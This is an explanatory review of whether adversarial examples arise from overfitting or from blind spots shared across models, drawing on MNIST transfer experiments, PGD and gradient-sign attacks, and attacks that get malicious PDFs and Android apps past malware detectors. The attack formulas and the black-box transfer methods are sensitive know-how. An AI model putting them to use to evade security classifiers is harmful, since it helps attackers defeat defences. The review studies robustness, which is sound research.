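# Do adversarial examples come from overfitting or from blind spots shared across models?

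## Adversarial examples and the two explanations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person would not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the most familiar case. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, correctly labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's input scale, which matches the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

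The weakness also affects data other than photographs and models other than deep networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces attacks of this kind to work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. It also notes that stronger attacks have broken many of the defences published since.

Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. One explanation is that each model has overfitted to chance patterns in its own training sample, which attackers exploit. The other is that models trained on the same kind of data share blind spots, even when their individual training examples differ. If overfitting is the cause, better training should fix the problem, and an attacker would have to find new weaknesses in every model. A shared blind spot would survive retraining, and an attacker could look for it in a model of their own.

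### Classifiers and their data

A classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to an input x. For an image, x is the list of pixel values. A neural network computes f using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights θ. Training changes the weights to lower the average of a loss L(θ, x, y) over a training set of labelled examples. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. A test set holds examples not used in training.

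The theory treats the training and test sets as samples from one probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. Accuracy on the test set estimates accuracy on new data from the same distribution, but it gives almost no information about inputs that the distribution hardly ever produces. Those inputs include most possible arrangements of 784 pixel values, which look like static. Part of the dispute is whether they also include adversarial examples.

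### Measuring and making small changes

The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues chose L∞ because image files discard detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the choice reasonable but arbitrary, since L∞ gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to an equal change across the whole image. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. For example, a small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255, a common L∞ limit,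 gives an L2 size of about 1.7. Changing just one value by 0.5 gives a much smaller L2 size but a much larger L∞ size.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they used a minimum-distortion attack. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the attack looks for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they minimized c·|r| + L(θ, x + r, l) with a standard numerical optimizer and searched over the constant c, which sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and getting the label l. With this attack, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that the network AlexNet classified them as ostriches.

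The one-step gradient sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is far cheaper:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in that direction. For a linear classifier, this is the most damaging perturbation the L∞ limit allows. If the classifier has n weights of average size m, the attack shifts its score by εmn, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect when n is large.

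Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

Here α is a small step length, and Π moves the input back within ε of the original if a step takes it outside. The attacker can restart from many random points and keep the best result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They also used PGD in adversarial training, which minimizes over θ the average of the highest loss the attack can reach within ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within ε. It is an upper limit on the model's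 true accuracy under attack, because a better attack can only lower it.

All these attacks need access to the model's gradients. An attacker who lacks that access for one model, the target, can build adversarial examples against another, the source, and try them on the target. If P examples fool the source and Q of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is Q/P. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls this the fooling rate.

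A transfer rate needs to be compared with the target model's error rate on clean images, because it counts every changed image the target gets wrong. A target that misclassifies 2% of clean images will show a transfer rate of roughly 2% even if the perturbation has no effect on it. The rate also depends on the attack. A minimum-distortion attack stops as soon as the source model's answer changes, at that model's decision boundary (the surface in input space where its answer changes). A target whose boundary is slightly further out will classify the same image correctly, although it has almost the same weakness. A low transfer rate under this attack is therefore poor evidence that two models differ.

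### The overfitting explanation

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training sample that do not hold for new data from the same source. According to the overfitting explanation of adversarial examples, a classifier's answers close to ordinary images depend on such patterns, and an attack finds the directions in which they produce wrong answers. An obvious difficulty is that the vulnerable networks do well on test data, which is the usual sign that a model has not overfitted.

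Tanay and Griffin argue that overfitting can produce adversarial examples without lowering test accuracy. In a simplified picture, the images of two classes form two patches on a flat sheet of paper, and the decision boundary is a second sheet that cuts through the paper between them. Every training and test image lies on the paper, so accuracy depends only on where the second sheet cuts it, not on its angle. If the second sheet tilts until it almost lies on top of one patch, a small step off the paper from that patch crosses the boundary. Tanay and Griffin attribute this tilt to overfitting caused by too little regularization (a penalty on extreme weights, for instance), and argue that a proper level of regularization prevents the strongest adversarial examples.

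People in this debate have used "overfitting" for two kinds of weakness. One is sample-specific, meaning it depends on which examples were in the training set. The other is run-specific, meaning it depends on the random starting weights or the order of training, even when the data stays the same. Only sample-specific weakness is overfitting in the strict sense, but Szegedy and colleagues were thinking of run-specific weakness when they wrote that one would naturally expect the exact form of the smallest perturbations to be a "random artifact".

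Run-specific weakness is the easier of the two to test, and Goodfellow and colleagues made an early attempt in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random seeds and combined them into an ensemble. At an ε of 0.25, adversarial examples aimed at a single member gave the whole ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, against 91.1% for examples aimed at all twelve, so quirks of single runs can explain little of the error. The experiment does not test sample-specific weakness, because all twelve networks learned from the same images. It also used a large perturbation. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that failures peculiar to one network are common when the perturbation is very small. They call these failures "blind spots" of a particular model, which reverses the older usage,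 where blind spots are shared across models.

### The blind-spot explanation

In that older usage, a shared blind spot is a region of input space where models trained on different samples from the same source fail in the same way. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "intrinsic blind spots" whose structure depends on the data distribution "in a non-obvious way". They did not explain how it depends on the distribution, and the possible explanations differ considerably.

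The source may have a coverage gap, a region where it yields few or no examples, so that training does not constrain the model's answer there. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists a version of this idea as "data incompletion". But a gap alone does not explain why models share errors. If nothing in the data settles the answer, two networks may answer differently there, and an input that fools one would fool the other only by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this objection to explanations based on overfitting and extreme nonlinearity, asking why several very flexible models should label such points the same way. The objection applies equally to coverage gaps, which become shared blind spots only if something else the models have in common leads them to make the same mistake there.

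Adversarial examples may instead come from a fragile pattern in the data source, which predicts the label on new data but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call this a non-robust feature and argue that classifiers trained on independent samples will tend to learn similar ones. Suppose a faint texture, invisible to people, accompanied nearly every photograph of a cat. A model could learn this real pattern from data with nothing missing, and an attacker could still fool the model by forging the texture.

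Models may also fail alike because of the learning method or the network itself, rather than the data. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was most of the explanation, arguing that common networks behave too much like linear classifiers, in which tiny changes add up. More recent comparisons of architectures are consistent with the general idea. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports shared vulnerabilities between ordinarily trained networks of closely related design, such as the smallest and middle-sized versions of one architecture. For detectors of faked images, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) links transfer to what the source and target share. A shared backbone (the main body of the network, which turns the image into features) mattered more under one attack, and shared pretraining and training data mattered more under another. This is an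 association, since the study did not measure the detectors' gradients or internal representations. It does point to a problem for experiments with separate training sets. Two detectors may learn from separate collections of faces but start from the same pretrained network, in which case they still share a great deal of data.

### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues also conjectured that adversarial inputs lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit. In their tests on images of digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet about half still received the right label. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. They suggested that the pockets are so improbable that a test set never contains one, but so densely spread, like the rational numbers among the reals,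 that one lies close to virtually every test image.

Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a working classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes every random test. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier gets those wrong. A classifier can therefore have perfect test accuracy and still be vulnerable at every input.

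That shows such pockets are possible, and Tanay and Griffin went on to ask what mechanism would make a trained network so strange. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that high nonlinearity allows them. Goodfellow and colleagues found fine pockets especially hard to reconcile with transfer, because separate networks would need to have them in the same precise places, and proposed broad, continuous regions instead. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) also disputes the low probability, but it relies on an assumption of locally linear behaviour, not on measurement. The pocket conjecture fits either overfitting or blind spots, since pockets could be accidents of one training run or could lie in a gap that every sample from the data source leaves open.

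### What each explanation predicts

Disjoint training subsets are drawn from the same source but have no examples in common. The table shows how well adversarial examples would transfer between models trained on such subsets, and how stronger regularization and more data would affect them, if overfitting or shared blind spots were the only cause.

| Cause | Transfer between disjoint subsets | Stronger regularization | More data from the same source |
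|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-specific weakness | No higher than the baseline | Vulnerability falls | Vulnerability falls |
| Run-specific weakness | No higher than the baseline, even if the models share all their data | Vulnerability falls if separate runs come to agree | No clear prediction |
| Coverage gap | High if the models fill the gap alike | Little change, unless it alters how they fill the gap | Vulnerability falls where examples are rare; no change where the source yields none |
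| Shared fragile pattern | High | Little change, unless the model drops the pattern | Little change, since new data confirm the pattern |
| Learning method or network | High between similar networks | Little change, unless it alters the trait at fault | Little change |

The transfer column is the easiest to overinterpret, because transfer between networks trained on disjoint subsets does not show that a coverage gap exists. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and reported that adversarial examples made against one fooled the other well above the baseline. The networks had no training images in common, so the cause cannot be purely specific to one half. But both halves come from the same source, so they lack the same kinds of image and contain the same correlations between pixels and labels, including fragile ones. The networks in such tests usually share a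 learning method as well. Any of these could produce the common failure.

Incomplete transfer is just as easy to misread, because networks trained on separate halves usually differ in their random seed too. Training a control pair on the same half from different seeds separates the two effects. If examples transferred at 60% within the control pair and at 45% across the halves, the 15-point difference would reflect the change of sample, and the control pair's 40-point shortfall from full transfer would reflect the change of run, for that attack and that ε. Such comparisons cannot distinguish a coverage gap from a fragile pattern, because both halves have the gap and the pattern. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to alter the data, either by supplying images where the source had none or by breaking the link between the pattern and the label.

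## The first test: networks trained on two halves of MNIST

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one network also cause errors in a network trained on different data. The question arose from a simpler experiment, in which classifiers of different designs were trained on the same MNIST images.

### Different classifiers, same data

The simpler experiment used six classifiers. Three were linear and differed only in the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This penalty also raised the distortion needed to fool them. Two were networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, which pass their input through an S-shaped curve. One had 100 units per hidden layer and the other had 200. The sixth was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input.

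For each classifier, the researchers ran the minimum-distortion attack on training images until the classifier got every one wrong. They then tested the other five classifiers on the changed images. They measured the size of a change as the root mean square over the 784 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Multiplying that figure by 28 gives the L2 norm. The table gives each classifier's error rate, with its error on unchanged training images at the bottom.

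| Images changed to fool | Average size | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
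| 100-100 network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200 network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Unchanged images | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

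Some of the apparent transfer is ordinary error. The linear classifier with strong decay gets 21.2% of unchanged images wrong, so its 21.1% error on images made against the 100-100 network shows no transfer. Results for the two sigmoid networks are easier to interpret because these networks make no errors on unchanged images or on images with noise of size 0.1. Images made against the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and the reverse rate was 6.6%.

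The amount of distortion also differs from row to row. Images made against the linear classifier with strong decay fooled both sigmoid networks almost half the time, but they were more than twice as distorted as images made against the sigmoid networks themselves. The high rate in that row may therefore reflect the greater distortion as much as a shared weakness.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool models with different settings too. But all six classifiers had learned from the same sample of digits, so the examples might still have depended on quirks of that sample.

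### Splitting the training set

The researchers divided the 60,000 training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained three sigmoid networks. On the first half, they trained a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and a large one with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. On the second half, they trained a third network with the same design as the small one. Comparing the large network with the third let them change both the design and the training set.

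Each network classified its own half perfectly and misclassified 2.3% to 2.5% of the other half. Errors on the separate test set were 2.0% to 2.1%. The gap between training error and error on unseen data, the usual measure of overfitting, was therefore a little over two percentage points.

This time the attack changed test images, which none of the networks had seen in training. It again continued until the source network misclassified all of them, which took an average distortion of about 0.06. The researchers tested the other two networks on the altered images, then repeated the test with each change scaled up to a distortion of 0.1 in the same direction. As a control, they also tested images with random noise at both distortion levels.

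| Test images | Size | Small network, first half | Large network, first half | Small network, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to fool small network, first half | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Changed to fool large network, first half | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Changed to fool small network, second half | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
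| Small network, first half, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Large network, first half, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Small network, second half, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Szegedy and colleagues describe the enlargement as 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two-thirds. They may have divided the added 0.04 by the larger figure, which gives 40%. Their printed formula, taken literally, sets the L2 norm to 0.1, which would shrink the changes to about a seventeenth of their original size. The formula matches the reported sizes only if the norm in it means the root mean square.

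### What the two halves had in common

In all four comparisons, adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half caused more errors in a network trained on the other half than noise did. At the smallest distortion that fooled the source network, the error rates were 5.1% to 8.2%, two to four times the rate for noise. Enlarging the distortions raised the error rates to 22% to 50%, roughly eight to eighteen times the rate for noise. If the weakness were purely specific to the training sample, these rates would have stayed near the noise level.

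The noise control is weaker than it looks. Noise of size 0.06 raised the networks' error rates by at most half a percentage point over those on clean test images, so the control mainly measures the clean error rate a second time. Goodfellow and colleagues later explained that random changes to different pixels push a linear score up about as often as down, so on average they cancel. The control rules out the idea that any disturbance of this size would fool the networks, but not that many structured disturbances would, including ones not designed to fool a network. A stronger control would have given each image the adversarial change computed for a different image.

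The enlarged changes may also have been big enough to turn one digit into another. Their size of 0.1 is equivalent to an L2 norm of 2.8. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST images with different labels, leaving out the 1s, and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart. A change of about that length does not necessarily alter the digit, since in the same comparison random noise with an L2 norm of 4.8 left a 4 still a 4. But Szegedy and colleagues do not report having people check the enlarged images. If some had become ambiguous, the transfer rates would be too high for every pair of networks, including the pair trained on the same half.

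### What depended on the half

The training sample also had a large effect on how well the enlarged images transferred. Those made against the small first-half network fooled the large first-half network 98% of the time and the second-half network, which had the same shape as the source, 43% of the time. Changing the shape therefore reduced transfer by two points, while changing the training data reduced it by 57. Images made against the large network followed the same pattern, fooling the small first-half network 96% of the time and the second-half network 22% of the time.

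Differences between training runs probably don't explain so large a gap. The two first-half networks had different shapes, so they could not have started from the same weights, yet their enlarged adversarial examples transferred between them almost completely. The second half has no comparable figure because only one network was trained on it. That network's enlarged examples fooled the small first-half network, which had the same shape, 27% of the time and the large one 50% of the time, so sharing the source's shape did not make a network easier to fool.

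The effect of the training half is hard to see when the distortions are not enlarged. The two transfer rates within the first half were 26.2% and 6.25%, and the lower one falls inside the range for transfer across halves. In the earlier experiment, where all the networks shared their data, the two sigmoid networks had similarly uneven rates of 20.3% and 6.6%.

That would be a mistake, because the minimum-distortion attack moves images only just across the source's decision boundary. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed how easily such images can lose their effect. They blurred adversarial digits made against a network with the same layer sizes as the small ones here. The blur cut the network's error on those digits from 99.9% to 43.5%, while its error on clean digits rose only from 1.8% to 2.6%. They had hoped to push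 the images out of blind spots that they "initially assumed to be small and localized", but no amount of blur or noise brought the error down to its level on clean digits.

The 57-point gap also doesn't measure how much of the weakness is sample-specific. The second-half network might have the same weak direction as the first-half networks, but with its boundary a little further out, in which case a perturbation of size 0.15 might have fooled it nearly every time. Or it might lack the weakness for many images, and transfer would level off as the perturbations grew. Results at two sizes are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

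### How people read the result

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal and not just the results of overfitting" to one model or one choice of training set. The word "just" leaves room for a contribution from overfitting, and they also wrote that the examples' effectiveness "decreases considerably" on a network trained on the other half. Both statements fit the table. Their summary also says that a "relatively large fraction" of examples fools a network trained on separate data, which describes the enlarged images well, but 5% to 8% is hardly a large fraction.

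Later accounts tended to report that adversarial examples transferred between the networks but omit that they became less effective. Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, wrote that models trained on different subsets often misclassify the same example, and took this as a sign of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms". The experiment cannot single out the training method as the cause, because the three networks shared both their training method and their data source. ICLR (2024), a major machine-learning conference, made the 2013 paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

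The statistician Cosma Shalizi took a more sceptical view in slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, which he later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He agreed that the networks were not overfitting "in any obvious sense", since they did well on new images from the same pool. He suggested that a finite training set leaves big gaps around every example, and that training to do well on such data does nothing to make a network behave smoothly inside the gaps.

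Like coverage gaps, these explain why each network is vulnerable but not why two networks should make the same mistakes. David Choi raised another idea at the meeting that has the same limitation. He pointed out that in a space of very many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies close to its surface, so most images might be near some decision boundary. That would make it easy to find a short path to an error for any one network, but it wouldn't explain why the same path leads to an error in another.

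In an exchange in Shalizi's notes, Ryan Tibshirani suggested that the vulnerability might be a matter of stability, meaning how much a classifier changes when its training data change. Shalizi replied that stability results concern the average error, which can stay the same while the classifier itself changes a lot. In the split experiment, for example, all three networks had almost the same test error but responded very differently to the enlarged images.

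In the notes, Shalizi mistakenly gives 0.1 as the size of the random noise that cut accuracy to 51%. The size in the paper is 1.

### An earlier test on malicious PDFs

Shalizi also wanted someone to try the attack on a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had already done something close to this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first released in 2013, where they attacked support vector machines and small neural networks that detect malicious PDF files. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field that shares an author with the malware paper, trace the first demonstration of transfer between learning algorithms to this earlier line of work.

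The malware experiment also used separate training samples. The researchers randomly split 500 malicious and 500 harmless files into training and test sets of 500 each, and repeated this five times. They trained the target detector on the training set and the attacker's own detector on only 100 files from the test set. Both detectors classified files by their keyword counts, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Attacks built on the attacker's detector succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full access to the target. With full access, adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine.

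The attacker's detector learned from labels the target had assigned, which could have made the two detectors more alike. But Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the true labels, because the target had classified almost all of those files correctly.

The cause of the transfer is easier to see with PDFs than with pixels. The keywords the attack added most often, such as the one marking a file as prepared for fast web viewing, occur mainly in harmless PDFs. They are real evidence that a file is harmless, and any sample of files will contain that evidence, but an attacker can forge it by adding a few words. This fragile pattern in the data source explains the transfer without overfitting or a coverage gap. Digits may not work the same way, since nobody had identified a comparable pattern in the MNIST images.

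Biggio and colleagues used "blind spots" to mean regions that the detector labels harmless but that contain few or no examples. They expected attacks that ended in such regions to be unreliable, because the target's behaviour there is hard to predict from the training data. To avoid these regions, they added a term that steered the attack towards areas where harmless files are common. The term helped against neural networks and some nonlinear support vector machines, even when the attacker had full access to the target, because the attack often got stuck without it. It made attacks on linear support vector machines less successful. The results therefore do not settle whether attacks that end in blind spots transfer less well.

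### Limits of the split experiment

The malware study averaged its results over several splits and plotted error bars. Szegedy and colleagues used one split and three networks, and reported neither error bars nor the number of test images. Every error rate they report with a decimal for adversarial images in the split experiment is, after rounding, a whole number of 256ths (6.25% is 16 out of 256), so they may have used 256 images. If so, the lowest rate across halves, 5.1%, is 13 errors, where noise would produce about six. That is weak evidence on its own. The images with enlarged distortions give much stronger evidence, since even their lowest rate, 22%, would be 56 errors, where noise would produce about seven.

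Variation between networks is a bigger problem than the number of images. The two first-half networks differed only in their shape and starting weights, yet their enlarged images fooled the second-half network at rates of 43% and 22%. Because single pairs differed that much, the experiment can show that transfer across halves was well above noise and well below transfer within the first half, but it cannot give a typical rate for either. The table also counts all wrong answers alike, so it does not show whether a second network gave the same wrong digit as the first, which would be better evidence of a common weakness than two unrelated mistakes.

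All three networks were small, fully connected sigmoid networks. Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results for convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, and only preliminary evidence from AlexNet that these might behave similarly.

MNIST is an unusual dataset because its pixels are nearly all black or white. As *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) points out, a model can resist small L∞ changes by learning to round each pixel to black or white. Photographs don't allow this shortcut. Even on MNIST, networks reached high accuracy on clean digits long before they became robust. Schott, Rauber and colleagues wrote in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) that every existing network for these digits could be fooled by changes that were small or made no sense to a person.

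## Later experiments with separate training sets

The 2013 experiment used one split of MNIST and three small networks. Later researchers tried more subsets, other learning techniques and photographs. Some also took measurements to explain why an attack built using a model trained on one sample works against a model trained on another.

### Five subsets and five techniques

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow divided 50,000 MNIST images into five disjoint subsets of 10,000. They trained five kinds of model on each subset: a convolutional network, a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), a linear support vector machine, a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single pixels) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. For each of the 25 models, they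 altered all 10,000 test images and counted how many the other four models of the same kind misclassified.

Transfer exceeded 94% between logistic regressions and was at least 49% between deep networks. It was lower for the other three techniques.

The logistic regressions give the clearest result because their training problem has no separate local solutions, so the random seed hardly matters and any difference between two of them comes from the data. Different samples evidently gave them nearly the same weakness, at least for changes this large. Deep networks also differ in their starting weights, and the researchers trained only one per subset, so either the sample or the training run could explain why adversarial examples didn't always transfer between them. Nearest-neighbour classifiers depend most on the sample, because each answer comes from a single stored image and a new sample replaces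 all the stored images.

The attacks differed in strength, which complicates the comparison between techniques. For the networks, logistic regressions and nearest-neighbour classifiers, the researchers used the one-step gradient sign attack with an ε of 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1. For the support vector machines, they used a different attack with its own scale. Judging by the settings they chose in a later experiment to make the two attacks equal in size, the changes to the support vector machines' images were about a quarter as large. The decision-tree attack altered very few pixels, and in that later experiment its average change was less than a tenth of the others'. Lower transfer between support vector machines or trees may therefore reflect smaller changes, and is weak evidence of how similar the models were.

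Papernot and colleagues report neither a random-noise control nor the stronger control of swapping adversarial changes between images. Noise alone probably cannot explain a rate of 49%, since the sigmoid networks of 2013 misclassified only 4% to 5% of digits with random noise of size 0.3. But an ε of 0.3 allows changes up to three times the size of the enlarged ones in the 2013 experiment.

The same paper describes attacks on classifiers that Amazon and Google trained automatically from uploaded MNIST images. The researchers began with 100 digits from outside the training set, used the online classifier to label these digits and altered copies of them, and trained their own model on the labels. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the adversarial examples made against a logistic regression trained this way, and Google's mislabeled 88.94%. These rates are weaker evidence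 about models trained on separate samples, because the attacker's model was trained on the target's labels and could have reproduced errors specific to the target.

### A separate sample for the attacker

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) removed that link. They used only the digits 8 and 9 and repeated their experiment ten times with different splits. Each time, they trained the target models on 5,900 images and the source models on 5,900 different ones with their true labels, then attacked 1,000 test images. They aimed to maximize the loss within an L2 limit, so the attack did not stop just across the source's decision boundary as a minimum-distortion attack does.

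They compared linear and curved support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear classifiers fitted by least squares with a penalty on large weights), small neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each had a strongly and a weakly regularized version. The neural networks, for example, had a weight decay of either 0.01 or zero.

To explain the results, they derived three measures from the loss. Let ℓ be the target's loss on an image x with label y, and ℓ̂ the source's loss. For a small change δ, the target's loss is approximately

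ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x)

An attacker with an L2 limit of ε moves the image along the source's gradient, so δ = ε∇ℓ̂ / |∇ℓ̂|. The target's loss then rises by about

Δℓ ≈ ε · S · R

where

S = |∇ℓ| and R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (|∇ℓ̂| |∇ℓ|)

S is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how quickly the target's loss can rise. R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With full access to the target, R is 1. If R is 0.5, the attacker needs twice the ε to raise the loss by the same amount.

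The third measure is the variance of the source's loss when the training set D changes:

V = E_D[ℓ̂²] − (E_D[ℓ̂])²

Here E_D is the average over training sets drawn from the same data source. A high V means the loss the attacker tries to raise depends heavily on which examples the source model learned from. Demontis and colleagues estimated V from ten training sets.

Weakly regularized targets had larger gradients and were easier to attack directly, for all five techniques that the gradient attack could handle. Strongly regularized source models produced attacks that transferred better on average, most clearly at an ε of 2. These sources did about as well with only 20% of the data, or 1,180 images. Attacks from source models with a higher V transferred less well, and when R was higher, the effect of a transferred attack was closer to that of a direct one. The main results also held for detectors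 of Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

### Shared and sample-specific parts

These results fit a mixture of shared and sample-specific weakness. A simple calculation, which goes beyond the paper's own analysis, shows why. Suppose a model's gradient is c + u, where c is the average over all training samples from the data source and u is the part peculiar to one sample. Two models trained on independent samples have the same c, but their u parts point in unrelated directions. The cosine between their gradients is then roughly

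R ≈ |c|² / (|c|² + |u|²)

If all the weakness were sample-specific, the shared part c would be zero and attacks would not transfer. R would be 1 if all of it were shared, and 0.5 if c and the sample-specific part u were equally long. In that last case, if stronger regularization halved u in the source model without changing c, R would rise to about 0.63, and the attack would transfer better even though the target had not changed.

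An attacker with full access can exploit both parts of the target's gradient, but an attacker with a separate sample can usually exploit only c. This explains how regularization can make a model both harder to attack and a better source of attacks on other models.

The finding about targets is weak evidence of overfitting by itself. Weight decay shrinks gradients in general, including any part shared across models, so a regularized model could become harder to fool without losing any accidental patterns. The finding about sources is more informative. The attack depends only on the direction of the source's gradient, not its size, so regularization must have turned that gradient towards the targets' gradients. In a linear classifier for two classes, the gradient's direction is the same everywhere, so a smoother loss surface cannot explain the better transfer, and the random seed has little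 influence. For the linear models, then, the better transfer is fairly direct evidence that weak regularization had added a part to the gradient that was specific to the training sample. For the neural networks, the part of the gradient peculiar to each model could also come from the random starting weights.

Demontis and colleagues calculated V on unaltered test images, so it measures how much the loss on ordinary digits varies with the sample. It is only indirect evidence of how much the response to an attack varies.

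In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial training with small perturbations made a source model's attacks transfer better, while training with large ones made them transfer worse. They attribute this to a trade-off, in which adversarial training makes the model's loss smoother but its gradients less similar to those of ordinary models. Four common ways of modifying the training data or labels, such as blending two images, also made gradients less similar and attacks less transferable. The modifications that gave the best accuracy on new data gave the worst transfer. A source model that overfits less therefore does not necessarily share more of the target's weaknesses, since it may have learned from a noticeably different distribution.

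Results for robust source models are mixed too. In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models reduced the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet classifiers to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for examples made on ordinary models. But *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found no consistent relation between a model's rank and how well attacks made on it transferred. The correlations for nine attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

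### Models with no classes in common

Two samples of digits contain different images but the same ten classes. Experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, removed that overlap in classes. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes networks trained from scratch on two sets of 500 classes with none in common. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, went further and tried to make the target network give a particular wrong answer.

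They built 30 broad classes from ImageNet, such as "snake" and "big cat", and gave 15 to the source models and the other 15 to the targets. In one version, the two groups had similar themes, with different dogs, cats and vehicles on each side. In the other, the themes differed. For example, the source models had all the dogs and the targets had all the cats.

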